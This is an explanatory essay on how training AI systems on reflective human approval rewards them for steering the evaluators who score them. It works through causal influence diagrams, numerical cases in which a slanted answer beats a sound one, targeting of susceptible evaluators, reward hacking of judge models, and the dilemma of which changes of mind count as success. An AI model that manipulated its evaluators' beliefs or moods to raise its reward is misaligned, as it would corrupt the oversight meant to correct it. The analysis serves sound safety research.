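# Incentives for an AI system to shape the human reflection that scores its outputs

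## How judgments reached after reflection become a training reward

Developers train many AI systems with reinforcement learning. The system produces outputs, each output gets a score called the reward, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The policy is the rule that maps a question to an answer, which in a chatbot is the trained language model.

In mathematics or programming, a computer can often supply the reward by checking a proof or running tests. Nobody knows how to write such a check for ethical questions. One proposal is to use human approval instead, given only after people have had time to think, read and discuss. The resulting score is post-deliberation approval. Each person who gives it is an evaluator, and several evaluators form a panel.

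The system's own answer is part of what the evaluators reflect on. It can win their approval through good reasoning, but also by steering them, which means changing their beliefs, values or attention in ways that do not depend on the answer's merit.

An AI system might be asked whether adding people whose lives are barely worth living improves the world. This question belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that asks how many people there should be and how well off. Suppose the system answers at length, and a panel spends a week on the answer before approving or rejecting it. The panel cannot look up the right answer, and both yes and no have problems. If the value of a population is the sum of the welfare in it, then 2 trillion people at a welfare of 1, who total 2 trillion, are better than 10 billion people at a welfare of 100, who total 1 trillion. The philosopher Derek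 Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Answering no is also awkward, since the extra people would have lives worth having and need not harm anyone.

### Questions without an answer key

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call questions conceptual when they have no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for settling them, yet people can make progress by weighing arguments. Political forecasts are also hard to grade today, but their outcomes eventually become known, and developers can practise on shorter forecasts in the meantime. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, points out that this feedback never comes in ethics. We can observe which moral views people settled on, but that doesn't establish whether those views are right. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, says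 that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so justifying them requires some appeal to human judgment.

Developers have substitutes for asking people every time. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) calibrates a language model on a few human ratings so that its scores approximate the expected human judgment. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) goes further and has the model write its own grading criteria. On a health benchmark, those criteria did about as well as physicians' criteria for two of the three models tested, so not every such reward needs fresh human verdicts. But that comparison used the physicians' criteria as the standard, and it is unclear whose criteria could serve as the standard for population ethics.

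If the reward must come from people, quick answers are the easiest to collect. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives several reasons to distrust them: fast judgments carry cognitive and ethical biases, people often lack the relevant knowledge, and some questions take more thought than a person can give them quickly. All three can affect answers to the population question. A hurried evaluator may picture a miserable life when the question specified one barely worth living, or may have no feel for the difference between a billion and a trillion. An evaluator with a week to answer has a chance to notice these problems.

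Some evidence also suggests that careful people can grade philosophical reasoning even when they cannot settle the conclusion. Cooper and colleagues had experts rate 951 critiques of short argumentative texts. One text claimed to derive an "ought" from an "is" using the premise that all of a certain aunt's beliefs are true. A critique that located the hidden "ought" in the wrong premise got overall scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05 from three raters, while one that located it in the right premise got 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00. When ratings diverged widely, the experts discussed the case, and a rater who had overlooked something could add a revised rating beside the original. The agreement is encouraging, but the evidence for it is limited because one expert rated 946 of the critiques and everyone else together contributed only 512 ratings.

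### Where the idea comes from

Philosophers already had a procedure for such questions, reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls set out in 1971. A person starts from considered judgments and looks for principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgment clash, the person revises one of them, and keeps adjusting until they fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls required that the person making the starting judgments be reasonably well informed, in a fit state to judge (not frightened or upset, for example), and without a stake in the result. In the "wide" version, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and thought experiments such as the repugnant conclusion. A panel member who finds the drab population in that thought experiment plainly worse, but also likes the idea of adding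 up welfare, has to give up one of these views or find another principle.

Rawls's conditions apply to the person who deliberates, not to whoever supplies the arguments. His ideal case hardly needs conditions on the supplier, because the person considers every plausible principle and all the relevant arguments. A panel with one week sees only a selection of the arguments, and the AI system has written much of that selection.

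Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied the idea to machines in a series of posts that began in 2014. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. By contrast, an agent that pursues some outcome in the world may choose means that its overseer would have refused. Christiano's Arbital article *Concrete approval-directed agents* connects the proposal to training by assuming a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm is available.

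Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment* tries to define a considered verdict precisely. He imagines receiving a question Q and working on it for a few days with all the ordinary tools and a function J that instantly answers any further question he asks it. R[Q, J] is the answer he finally writes down. If J(Q) = R[Q, J] for every question Q, then days of reflection with J's help lead to the same answer J would have given at the start, and Christiano says he has reached a reflective equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided J may randomize its answers.

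A stable equilibrium is not necessarily a good one. Christiano gives the example of an answer V that leads anyone who reads it to reply V to whatever question they are working on. He thinks such an extreme case is unlikely and expects intense scrutiny to catch milder ones, but he warns that a brute-force search through possible answers may find one that is "very persuasive without being accurate". To reduce the human's workload, his design consults the person on about 1% of questions and uses predictions of the person's answers for the rest.

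That machine learns to predict what a person would conclude, whereas reinforcement learning on approval trains a system to produce whatever people approve of. The difference shows up once the system's outputs influence the reflection used to score them.

### The training loop

The standard method is reward modelling, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defines as learning a reward function from interaction with the user and then optimising that function by reinforcement learning. The learned function, or reward model, is a second trained model that predicts human verdicts. It is used because people have limited time to give verdicts themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots while people gave feedback on about 0.1% of the interactions.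 A reward model would be needed even more if a panel took a week to judge each answer.

With the population question as the example, a full round goes like this.

1. Developers choose the question and give it to the policy. In the first round, nothing the system has written has yet reached the panel.
2. The policy writes an answer with arguments. Its wording settles which imaginary populations the reader will meet, in what order, what "barely worth living" means, and which objections get a reply.
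3. The panel reads the answer. This is the first contact: from here on the evaluators think partly with the system's examples and vocabulary.
4. The panel discusses it. Evaluators repeat the system's arguments to one another, so a point that moved one of them can reach the rest in a colleague's voice. If the developers let the panel put follow-up questions to the system, there is a further contact, now with text fitted to the doubts the evaluators have just voiced.
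5. The panel gives its verdict. The system need write nothing new here, but its answer may already have changed the standard of judgment. An evaluator who arrived believing that a good theory must respect our reactions to cases may leave believing that reactions to very large numbers count for nothing.
6. Developers train the reward model on this verdict and many others. It learns to estimate how likely a panel is to approve a given answer to a given question. No evaluator is in the room, but the verdicts in the data come from people whom the system's answers have already influenced.
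7. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training updates the policy. Here too there is no contact with people.
8. The next round begins, perhaps with the same evaluators. They bring along whatever beliefs and standards they took from earlier answers, so the contact carries over from one round to the next.

The update in the seventh step is usually simple arithmetic. Suppose the policy writes four answers to one question and the reward model scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The mean is 0.5. Training makes the last answer more likely, in proportion to its lead of 0.4 over the mean, and makes the 0.2 answer less likely. The calculation uses only the scores, not the reasons for them, so supplying a missing consideration would have the same effect on the update as opening with a flattering paragraph if both raised the score by the same amount.

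Approve-or-reject verdicts work poorly with this arithmetic, because four approvals leave no differences to learn from. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), which trains a system to reword search queries, found that 6.5% of the groups of answers had differing scores under a binary reward, compared with 44% under a graded reward built from expert criteria. Developers therefore have good reason to want graded scores, but these also register small differences in how well a panel receives a text, whatever caused them.

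*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an early attempt to build a reward model for philosophy by fine-tuning a language model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on the expert ratings of critiques from Cooper and colleagues. In one held-out test, the untrained model gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, and to 10% of the equally poor human-written ones. After training, it gave such scores to none. Other judge models helped select the model-written critiques, which may explain part of the gap between 29% and 10%. The next step is to train a policy against the judge, and the researchers expect reward hacking, in which the policy gets high scores by exploiting weaknesses in the judge.

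Better reward models would help only with predicting the panel's judgments more accurately. If a panel can be led to approve a bad answer, a reward model that predicts the panel perfectly will give that answer a high score.

### The case for the method

It can be good for an AI system to influence the panel. An evaluator who never changes her mind in response to a good argument is not deliberating, and a panel that ended the week with exactly the views it started with would have gained little. If the system notices a consideration about population size that philosophers have missed, its developers want the panel to hear it and be moved by it. A training signal that penalised every change of mind would lose most of what such a system could contribute.

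The method also requires less of people than writing the answer themselves would. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that a good enough judge of a debate between AI systems can follow and check an argument that she could not have produced. Thinking longer about each decision should reduce her errors, as Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* proposes, and colleagues can catch some of what she misses. Approval of answers is also a fairly modest thing to optimise. The developers see each answer before anything depends on it, and they can change the questions, the panel or the rules between rounds. Filan (2025) interviews David Lindner of Google DeepMind about a current descendant of this approach, which trains a system's individual actions against a human's sense of whether they are good.

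Replacing reflective judgments with quick approval would expose evaluators to the same influence and give them less time to recover from it. With an automated judge, someone would still have to choose or endorse its standard, presumably after some reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes advocates who call reflective equilibrium "the only defensible method" in moral theory. Even if that claim is too strong, a developer who rejects considered human verdicts should explain what else would make an answer about barely worthwhile lives a good one.

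All of this assumes that the panel has a single considered verdict that a good procedure can bring out. Carlsmith challenges this assumption with a case in which an advanced AI might be able to tell that a person would give one answer if it presented the question one way and a different answer if it presented it another way. The person could reach either answer after a week of honest thought. Whichever presentation the system uses, it has then helped to choose the verdict that becomes its reward.

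### Incentive, training and intention

The inference from "the reward favours steering" to "the system is trying to manipulate us" depends on three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

An incentive to steer exists if steering would raise the measured reward, whether or not any system ever does it. The incentive depends on the evaluators and the scoring rule, so one could look for it without any AI. People could write two answers of equal merit, one of them slanted, and comparable panels could score them.

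Training teaches the policy to steer human reflection only if the policy at least occasionally produces answers that do so, the reward model scores those answers higher, and the updates continue long enough to matter. If no sampled answer ever contains the slant that would be rewarded, the incentive may have no effect. Comparing the policy's answers before and after training provides the relevant evidence.

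A system intends to steer the panel if it internally represents the panel's beliefs as something to change and chooses its words to change them. An increase in steering during training does not show that this is happening. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* likewise separates misleading behaviour from intentional deception, because a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best.

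Suppose panels approve answers about population more often when the answers open with a warm portrait of one modest, contented life, even though the portrait adds nothing to the argument. The policy then has an incentive to include the portrait. If most answers open this way after twenty rounds, training has responded to that incentive. These openings skew the panel's verdicts even if the policy has no plan to influence the panel. It may have written a few by chance, and training then made them common because they scored well.

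## Why the reward gives the system a reason to influence its evaluators

Before training a system, developers can check whether it would have an incentive to influence its evaluators. The usual tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph of decisions, outcomes and rewards whose arrows show causal effects. Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since at least 1984 to help people make good decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead diagrams the decision a machine learning system faces, to work out which parts of the world the system could influence to get more reward.

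### Drawing a decision

One example is a system that recommends posts to a user and earns reward for clicks. The system picks posts using a model of the user's opinions. The posts may change those opinions, and so change what the user clicks on.

The choice of posts is the decision node, and the clicks are the utility node, which represents the reward. All the other variables are structure nodes. An arrow from a variable into the decision means the system can observe that variable when it chooses. This system observes its model of the user's opinions, but not the opinions themselves.

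A graph like this contains no quantities, so calculating anything requires a function for every node except the decision. Each function gives the node's value in terms of the nodes that point to it and some random noise. The decision gets its function only when the system adopts a policy, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected reward. Many different sets of functions fit the same graph, which affects what the graph can prove.

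### When influence pays

An older concept, value of control, is close to what we need. A variable has value of control if the system could get a higher expected reward by setting that variable directly. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) object in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this kind of test finds too many incentives. A chess program would gain from setting its opponent's next move to a resignation, but none of its own moves can do that. In the recommendation example, even the user's opinions from before they saw any posts can have value of control, although no choice of posts can change them.

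A better test is how much a decision affects the reward through one particular variable. Carey and colleagues illustrate this with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Doing so may affect students' test results directly, for example because they can watch the lecture twice, and indirectly by lowering attendance. To isolate the effect of attendance, we can imagine that the lecture stays offline but is attended by exactly the students who would have come if it had been online. The test result in this imaginary case is a nested counterfactual, because it contains one hypothetical (attendance if the lecture were online) inside another (the results with that attendance).

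The general version needs a little notation. Let X_d be the value that a variable X would take if the system chose d. Let U(X_d) be the reward if X took that value while everything else followed from the system's actual decision. An instrumental control incentive on X exists if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where both expectations take into account whatever the system observes before deciding. In other words, if we swap in the X that another decision would have produced and leave the rest alone, the expected reward changes. Mere side effects don't count. If every optimal policy happens to change X but X has no bearing on the reward, the two sides are equal.

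Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward. "Admits" means that at least one set of functions fitting the graph produces the incentive.

Here is an outline of the proof. If there is no such path, then either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the reward. In the first case, X_d equals X for every d, so the swap changes nothing. In the second, the swap changes X but not the reward. There is no incentive in either case.

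For the other direction, we can build a model in which the incentive appears on any graph that has such a path. The decision is 0 or 1, each node along the path copies the node before it, and all other nodes are 0. The reward then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1. If we give X the value it would have had under the decision 0, the nodes after it copy that 0 and the reward drops from 1 to 0.

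In the recommendation example, only the clicks and the changed opinions lie on a path of this kind. The developers want the system to influence clicks but not opinions. Changing opinions may also increase the system's reward, because it could be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, and posts that stir up strong feelings would then get more clicks. Evans and Kasirzadeh, in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), analysed a similar diagram and then ran a simulation in which a standard learning algorithm learned to recommend media that shifted the simulated users' preferences.

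### The diagram for a panel

A panel that reflects on an answer has much the same diagram as a user who reads posts. Let D be the answer, Q its soundness, B the evaluators' state of mind when they vote, and U their verdict. (Q stood for a question in Christiano's definition above, but from here on it means soundness.) The simplest version has four arrows:

- D → Q, because the answer's content determines how sound it is
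- D → B, because the evaluators read the answer and think about it
- Q → U, because the panel gives some credit for soundness
- B → U, because people vote according to what they believe and value at the time.

The diagram has a path from D through B to U, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on B. Choosing wiser evaluators or giving them another week may well weaken the incentive, but the path remains as long as they read the answer and then vote on it.

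Something similar can happen when a question does have a right answer. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a question-answering system that earns reward for correct predictions, which people read and act on. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence, and the company may go bankrupt as a result, making the prediction correct. An answer about population ethics can likewise cause the panel to agree with it, which is all that the reward measures, although it can't bring about the fact that would make it right.

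In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply the criterion to a reward that consists partly of approval. MONA is a Google DeepMind method that trains a system on the immediate reward for each step, including an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. They prove that the system then has a control incentive on its current situation and current reward, but not on anything later. Ordinary reinforcement learning also creates incentives over all later states and rewards.

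They also point out that, under their method, the system can still gain by manipulating the source of the approval, for example by giving a human rater an overly optimistic view of where an action will lead. Their result means that a system scored only on this week's verdict has no incentive to prepare the panel for next month's question. It still has an incentive to influence how the evaluators think about this week's answer, even if they deliberate all week, because a week of deliberation followed by one verdict is a single step.

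### A numerical example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Say the policy can give two answers to the question about lives barely worth living, and the probability that the panel approves is

0.5 + 0.1Q + 0.25B.

The sound answer has Q = 1 and doesn't change the evaluators' state of mind, so B = 0. The slanted answer has a gap in its argument, so Q = 0, but it opens with the previous section's warm portrait of a modest, contented life, which makes B = 1.

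| Case | Q | B | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Slanted answer | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Slanted answer, with B as the sound answer would have left it | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The slanted answer is optimal. The last row shows the nested counterfactual, in which the panel gets the slanted answer but has the state of mind it would have had after the sound one. Approval falls from 0.75 to 0.50, so there is an instrumental control incentive on B. Without its effect on B, the slanted answer would score 0.10 below the sound answer.

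The problem remains even if the system gets good enough at philosophy to write sound answers every time. A sound answer that also opened with the portrait would score 0.85, beating both of the others. Without its effect on B, it would score 0.60. Better reasoning and the portrait both raise the score, so the reward gives the policy no reason to give up either.

### The value of knowing the evaluators

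Suppose the portrait influences only 30% of evaluators instead of all of them, B = 0 for the rest, and each answer goes to a single evaluator. The slanted answer gets 0.75 from the susceptible evaluators and 0.50 from the others, which averages 0.575. The sound answer gets 0.60 from everyone, so a system that cannot tell the evaluators apart does best by always giving the sound answer.

A system that can tell which evaluators are susceptible does better, averaging 0.645, by giving the slanted answer to that 30% and the sound answer to everyone else. The gain of 0.045 is small, but the optimal policy changes from never slanting an answer to slanting 30% of them. A developer who tested this system only on evaluators who don't like the portrait would see only sound answers.

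The general concept is value of information, which a variable has if the system could reach a higher expected reward by observing it before deciding. This applies only to variables that the decision doesn't affect, such as an evaluator's existing susceptibility, and not to her state of mind after reading the answer. The graphical criterion is whether the variable could still carry information about a reward that the decision influences, given everything the system already observes.

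The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues illustrates this with a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. Knowing how active the person is would help the system, but it can observe only a step count, so it can use the steps to estimate activity. Also estimating walking distance from the same steps would add nothing.

Hiding the evaluators' names and backgrounds from the system may therefore achieve less than expected. If the evaluators can ask the system follow-up questions, those questions could serve the same role as the step count. An evaluator who asks what a life barely worth living feels like is probably more open to a warm description of such a life than one who asks how to add up welfare across different people. The system might also use the same information legitimately, for example by explaining the arithmetic more slowly to someone who is struggling with it.

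*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly a reward can favour knowledge of the evaluator. The paper studies questions that have true answers and represents the evaluator as a separate node in the diagram. In one example, a system learns from a human engineer's feedback to say whether pieces of code are correct, but the engineer may miss subtle faults. The developers want the system to report what it believes about the code, but it could instead learn to report what the engineer would believe.

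The theorems concern "robustly capable" systems, meaning systems whose policy stays optimal when circumstances change. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every robustly capable system gives the answers the evaluator would judge true rather than honest ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that gives the answers the evaluator would judge true, provided the training method has no way to select for an honest one.

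No real system is optimal under every possible shift, so "every" describes an ideal case. The result is still worrying for a panel, because the system only has to predict mistakes the evaluator would make anyway, without persuading anyone. An answer that changes how a panel thinks could also cause mistakes the panel would not otherwise have made.

### How strong the incentive is

We cannot tell from the graph whether this is a serious problem for a particular panel. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't help compare the strength of different incentives, yet that strength can affect which policy is optimal. In the numerical example, if we lower the weight on B from 0.25 to 0.05, the slanted answer scores 0.55 and the sound one still scores 0.60, so the optimal policy is to give the sound answer.

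Under the formal definition, the system nevertheless has an incentive on B. If the sound answer could have the slanted answer's effect on the evaluators, it would score 0.65 instead of 0.60. That effect raises the score, but by less than giving up the sound argument lowers it. With only these two answers available, the slanted one scores higher if the weight on B is above 0.10. At a weight of zero the incentive disappears, although the graph still has the same four arrows unless someone removes one.

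These weights are facts about people, so developers would have to measure them by experiment. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, expect the weights to depend on the system's power. A system whose outputs hardly affect anyone will probably have no incentive to change people, while one that can influence them easily often will have one. They add that a system can behave manipulatively even without this incentive, for instance because it learned to imitate manipulative text on the internet.

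### What the choice of nodes can hide

The choice of variables for the diagram also isn't always obvious. Carroll and colleagues note that a person's beliefs and preferences are hard to separate cleanly, and that an AI system may not represent them separately. "State of mind" in the panel's diagram covers moral views, mood, attention and trust in the system, and an answer may affect each of these differently.

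Carey and colleagues add that the absence of an incentive to influence one variable means little if another variable can act as its proxy. Suppose developers made the score independent of changes in the evaluators' moral views, but not of changes in their mood. If the same warm portrait shifts both, the policy will still score higher by including it, and the moral views will shift as before.

When a reward model scores an answer in the panel's place, there is no causal arrow from the answer to the evaluators' minds, so formally the system has no incentive to influence them. But if the people whose verdicts trained the reward model preferred answers that opened with the portrait, the reward model will score such answers higher, and the policy will be rewarded for the portrait just as it would be with a live panel.

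The same issue arises for the recommendation system if its reward is a prediction of the user's clicks. Everitt and colleagues say that this prediction must concern the user's original opinions and must not include the effect of earlier posts. This is harder to arrange for a panel, since the reason to ask for its verdicts after deliberation is that deliberation may change them.

### Convincing and steering follow the same path

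The panel's diagram simplifies by drawing an arrow from soundness (Q) directly to the verdict. An evaluator who approves an answer because it is sound must first notice that it is sound, which changes her state of mind (B). A more accurate diagram would include an arrow from Q to B, and perhaps every effect of the answer on the verdict should pass through B.

This creates a problem for anyone who wants to use the criterion as a test for manipulation. Suppose an evaluator has been picturing a miserable life when the question specified one barely worth living. She reads an answer that corrects this, recognizes her mistake, and changes her verdict. If we hold her state of mind as it would have been without the correction, approval drops, just as it did when we removed the effect of the portrait. A system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on B simply because its good arguments work.

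*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a good and a bad policy earn the same reward. A viewer likes either comedy or drama, with equal probability, and the system knows which. It can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive, and the viewer watches anything that matches their taste or is addictive. One policy always matches the viewer's taste and another always shows addictive material. Both get the maximum reward every time, and both belong to the same diagram.

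One might try to separate such cases by asking what the system intends. Ward and colleagues propose a definition of intention that researchers can test through behaviour. Roughly, a system intends an outcome of its action if it would find some other action just as good if that action were also guaranteed to produce the outcome. In the numerical example, we could guarantee that the sound answer affected the evaluators as the portrait does. The sound answer would then score 0.85, and a system that had chosen the slanted answer for this effect would switch. A policy that opens with the portrait only out of habit left over from training might keep doing so.

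The test helps distinguish a plan from a habit, but not steering from convincing. Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical conditions for intention are identical to those for an instrumental control incentive, and someone who makes an honest argument also intends to change minds. To count the correction about miserable lives as legitimate and the portrait as steering, we need a standard for which changes of mind are good, and the diagram can't provide one.

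## Which changes of mind the reward counts as success

An evaluator may come to approve of an answer because it made her realise that she had been picturing a miserable life when the question specified one barely worth living. She may also come to approve of an answer because its slant persuaded her. Before developers can reward one of these changes of mind and not the other, they have to decide which of the evaluator's standards should score an answer: the ones she had before reading it, the ones she has afterwards, or the ones she would have had if the AI system had written nothing.

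*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model that makes explicit the choice of which changes of mind count as success. It compares eight ways of making that choice and finds a flaw in each.

### A model in which standards can change

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, which has a set of situations, a set of actions, rules for how each action changes the situation, and one reward function that scores every step. The system's actions cannot change this reward function. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

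A dynamic-reward decision process, or DR-MDP, drops that last assumption by adding a set of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ covers anything about a person that affects how they evaluate the system's behaviour, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and an action can move the person from one θ to another. The evaluators' state of mind B had much the same role in the panel's diagram.

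A person in one state can also judge what happens while they are in another. Someone sober can object to a bartender pouring them a tenth drink, even though they will want it by the time they finish the ninth. Even if we recorded their drunkenness as part of the situation, the developers would still have to decide whether the sober or the drunk view of the tenth drink determines the reward.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach. In that case, the best policy is undefined until someone chooses which θ's scores to use.

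### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them puts him in the influenced state, and doing nothing returns him to his original one. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions like this:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
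|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob wants the system always to show it, even if he stopped being one. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose Bob scores each step from the state he is in when the system acts. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. Recommender systems trained on clicks approximate this, because a click reflects what the user likes at that moment. If the system shows conspiracy theories at each of H steps, original Bob scores the first step at −100 and influenced Bob scores each later one at 100, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1). Doing nothing earns 10H. Over two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so the system leaves Bob alone. Over three steps they are 100 and 30, so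 the system does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist, and the gap grows with more steps.

Under final reward, Bob scores every step by the views he ends up with. Influencing him now earns the system more reward even with a horizon of one step. If the system shows him conspiracy theories, he is influenced and gives that step 100. If it does nothing, he stays as he was and gives that step 10. The −100 that the original Bob would give to being shown conspiracy theories isn't counted, because his views have changed by the time he gives his score.

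Initial reward scores everything according to Bob's starting state. If Bob starts with his original views, the system leaves him alone, which seems right. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first interacts with him, it will keep him that way, and if he drifts back to his original views, it will make him a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would probably encourage these patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

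One could object that −100 is too small a penalty, because if original Bob is horrified by what he would become, the score he gives should get worse the longer he would remain a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could likewise raise his own scores to protect his way of life. Original Bob would then have to respond, and the two would keep adjusting their scores without end.

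One could also accept the numbers and conclude that turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is right because he ends up so pleased with it. This assumes that his scores from before and after the change are on the same scale and can be added together. Philosophers and economists dispute that assumption, and panels give a practical reason to doubt it.

### Why a panel's verdict resembles final reward

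A panel reads an answer, considers it for a week and then judges the whole answer by the views its members hold at the end of that week. This is close to final reward. The evaluators' earlier opinions count only if they still give them weight when they score the answer, and by then the answer may have changed their standards.

Carroll and colleagues draw the same comparison for ordinary training on human feedback. They treat each word fragment a language model writes as one step. The reader's opinion may shift as she reads, and she judges the whole text from the state she is in when she finishes. They admit that this stretches the idea of a preference change. If we instead treat the entire answer as one step, the model looks like a system trained to optimise only its next reward, and the reader's state could be the one before or after reading, depending on how we model her feedback. For a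 panel that votes only after a week of reflection, the later state is clearly the better one to use.

The comparison also assumes that readers start each new answer from the same state. Paid annotators with a page of guidelines may roughly meet this assumption, but a panel that serves for twenty rounds probably won't, since its members carry over what they learned from earlier answers. Final reward applied to one answer at a time may therefore understate how much influence can build up.

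The problem of scales comes up when an answer changes how generously people mark. Carroll and colleagues give numbers for this that we can apply to an evaluator who reads either a plain answer or a charming one. In her usual mood, she would give the plain answer 5 and the charming one 0. Once charmed, she would give them 25 and 20. She prefers the plain answer by 5 points in either mood, so the case isn't normatively ambiguous. But the plain answer leaves her in her usual mood and gets 5, while the charming one charms her and gets 20. Final reward therefore favours the answer she would rank lower in both moods.

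This failure goes away if she reads both answers and compares them in the same mood. Comparison does not help with Bob, because his two selves disagree about which action is better.

### Eight choices of whose standards count

Several of the eight objectives refer to what would have happened without the system. Carroll and colleagues define this as what would happen under a policy that always does nothing. The natural course of a person's standards is how they would change under that policy. The third column below assumes that Bob starts as his original self and that the horizon is longer than two steps.

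| Objective | Who scores the steps | What happens to Bob | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | He becomes a conspiracy theorist | Often pays for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | He becomes a conspiracy theorist | Ignores every earlier self, so any influence is fine if the final self approves |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | The system leaves him alone | Locks in starting views, and may leave later selves miserable |
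| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | The system leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve beyond their natural course, and can still push them off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided their standards follow the natural course | The system leaves him alone | May rule out nearly everything except doing nothing |
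| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | The system leaves him alone | Misses long-term harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One state that the developers choose | Depends on the choice | Needs a justification for the choice, and can push people away from the chosen state |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach, with a veto for each | The system leaves him alone | May allow only doing nothing |

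A system can push someone away from the state whose scores it maximises. In the paper's example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. By ambitious Derek's scores, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one. Once he is a poet, Derek hates it and would score each further step at −10. An assistant that maximises initial reward will still make him a poet and go on encouraging him, because it uses the scores he would have given before he changed.

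For a panel, the main problem with initial reward is that evaluators can't use what they learn in deliberation when they score answers. An evaluator who starts out wrongly picturing a miserable life would score the correction while still believing the mistake. Natural-shifts reward, one of several proposals that score answers by a counterfactual person's standards, lets her use what she would have worked out by herself, but it gives no credit for a consideration she could only have got from the system.

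ParetoUD is meant to allow influence when it is plainly welcome. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, which a policy has if every reachable self rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among such policies, ParetoUD selects one where no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore push Taylor towards either career.

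Philosophers have argued about a similar rule for nudges, which are ways of presenting choices so that people tend to choose a certain option. As Carroll and colleagues recount, Paul and Sunstein count a nudge as legitimate if the person later judges that it left them better off. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge can produce the preferences that approve of it, so he asks for the person's agreement both before and after. His rule would protect Bob, but it would also stop a panel from rewarding an argument that changed a firm opponent's mind, if the opponent would have rejected it beforehand as worse than no argument.

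No formula based only on the scores can fix this. Carroll and colleagues show why with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and peace and quiet at 10. Energised Diana scores a nudge at 100 and doing nothing at −100. The scores and transitions are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a formula based only on the scores and transitions has to treat them alike.

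One could object that the model of Diana must leave something out, such as what exercise does for her. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant for every case. Either way, to treat the cases differently, developers need to know more about the changes than how each self scores them. They might look, for example, at how the system causes a change.

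### What the horizon can and cannot fix

Developers might hope to avoid the question by limiting how far ahead the system plans. Influence often lowers the reward at first, as it did with Bob, and a system with a short horizon may never make up the loss. Theorem 1 in Carroll and colleagues' paper gives conditions under which a system with a long horizon is guaranteed to make it up.

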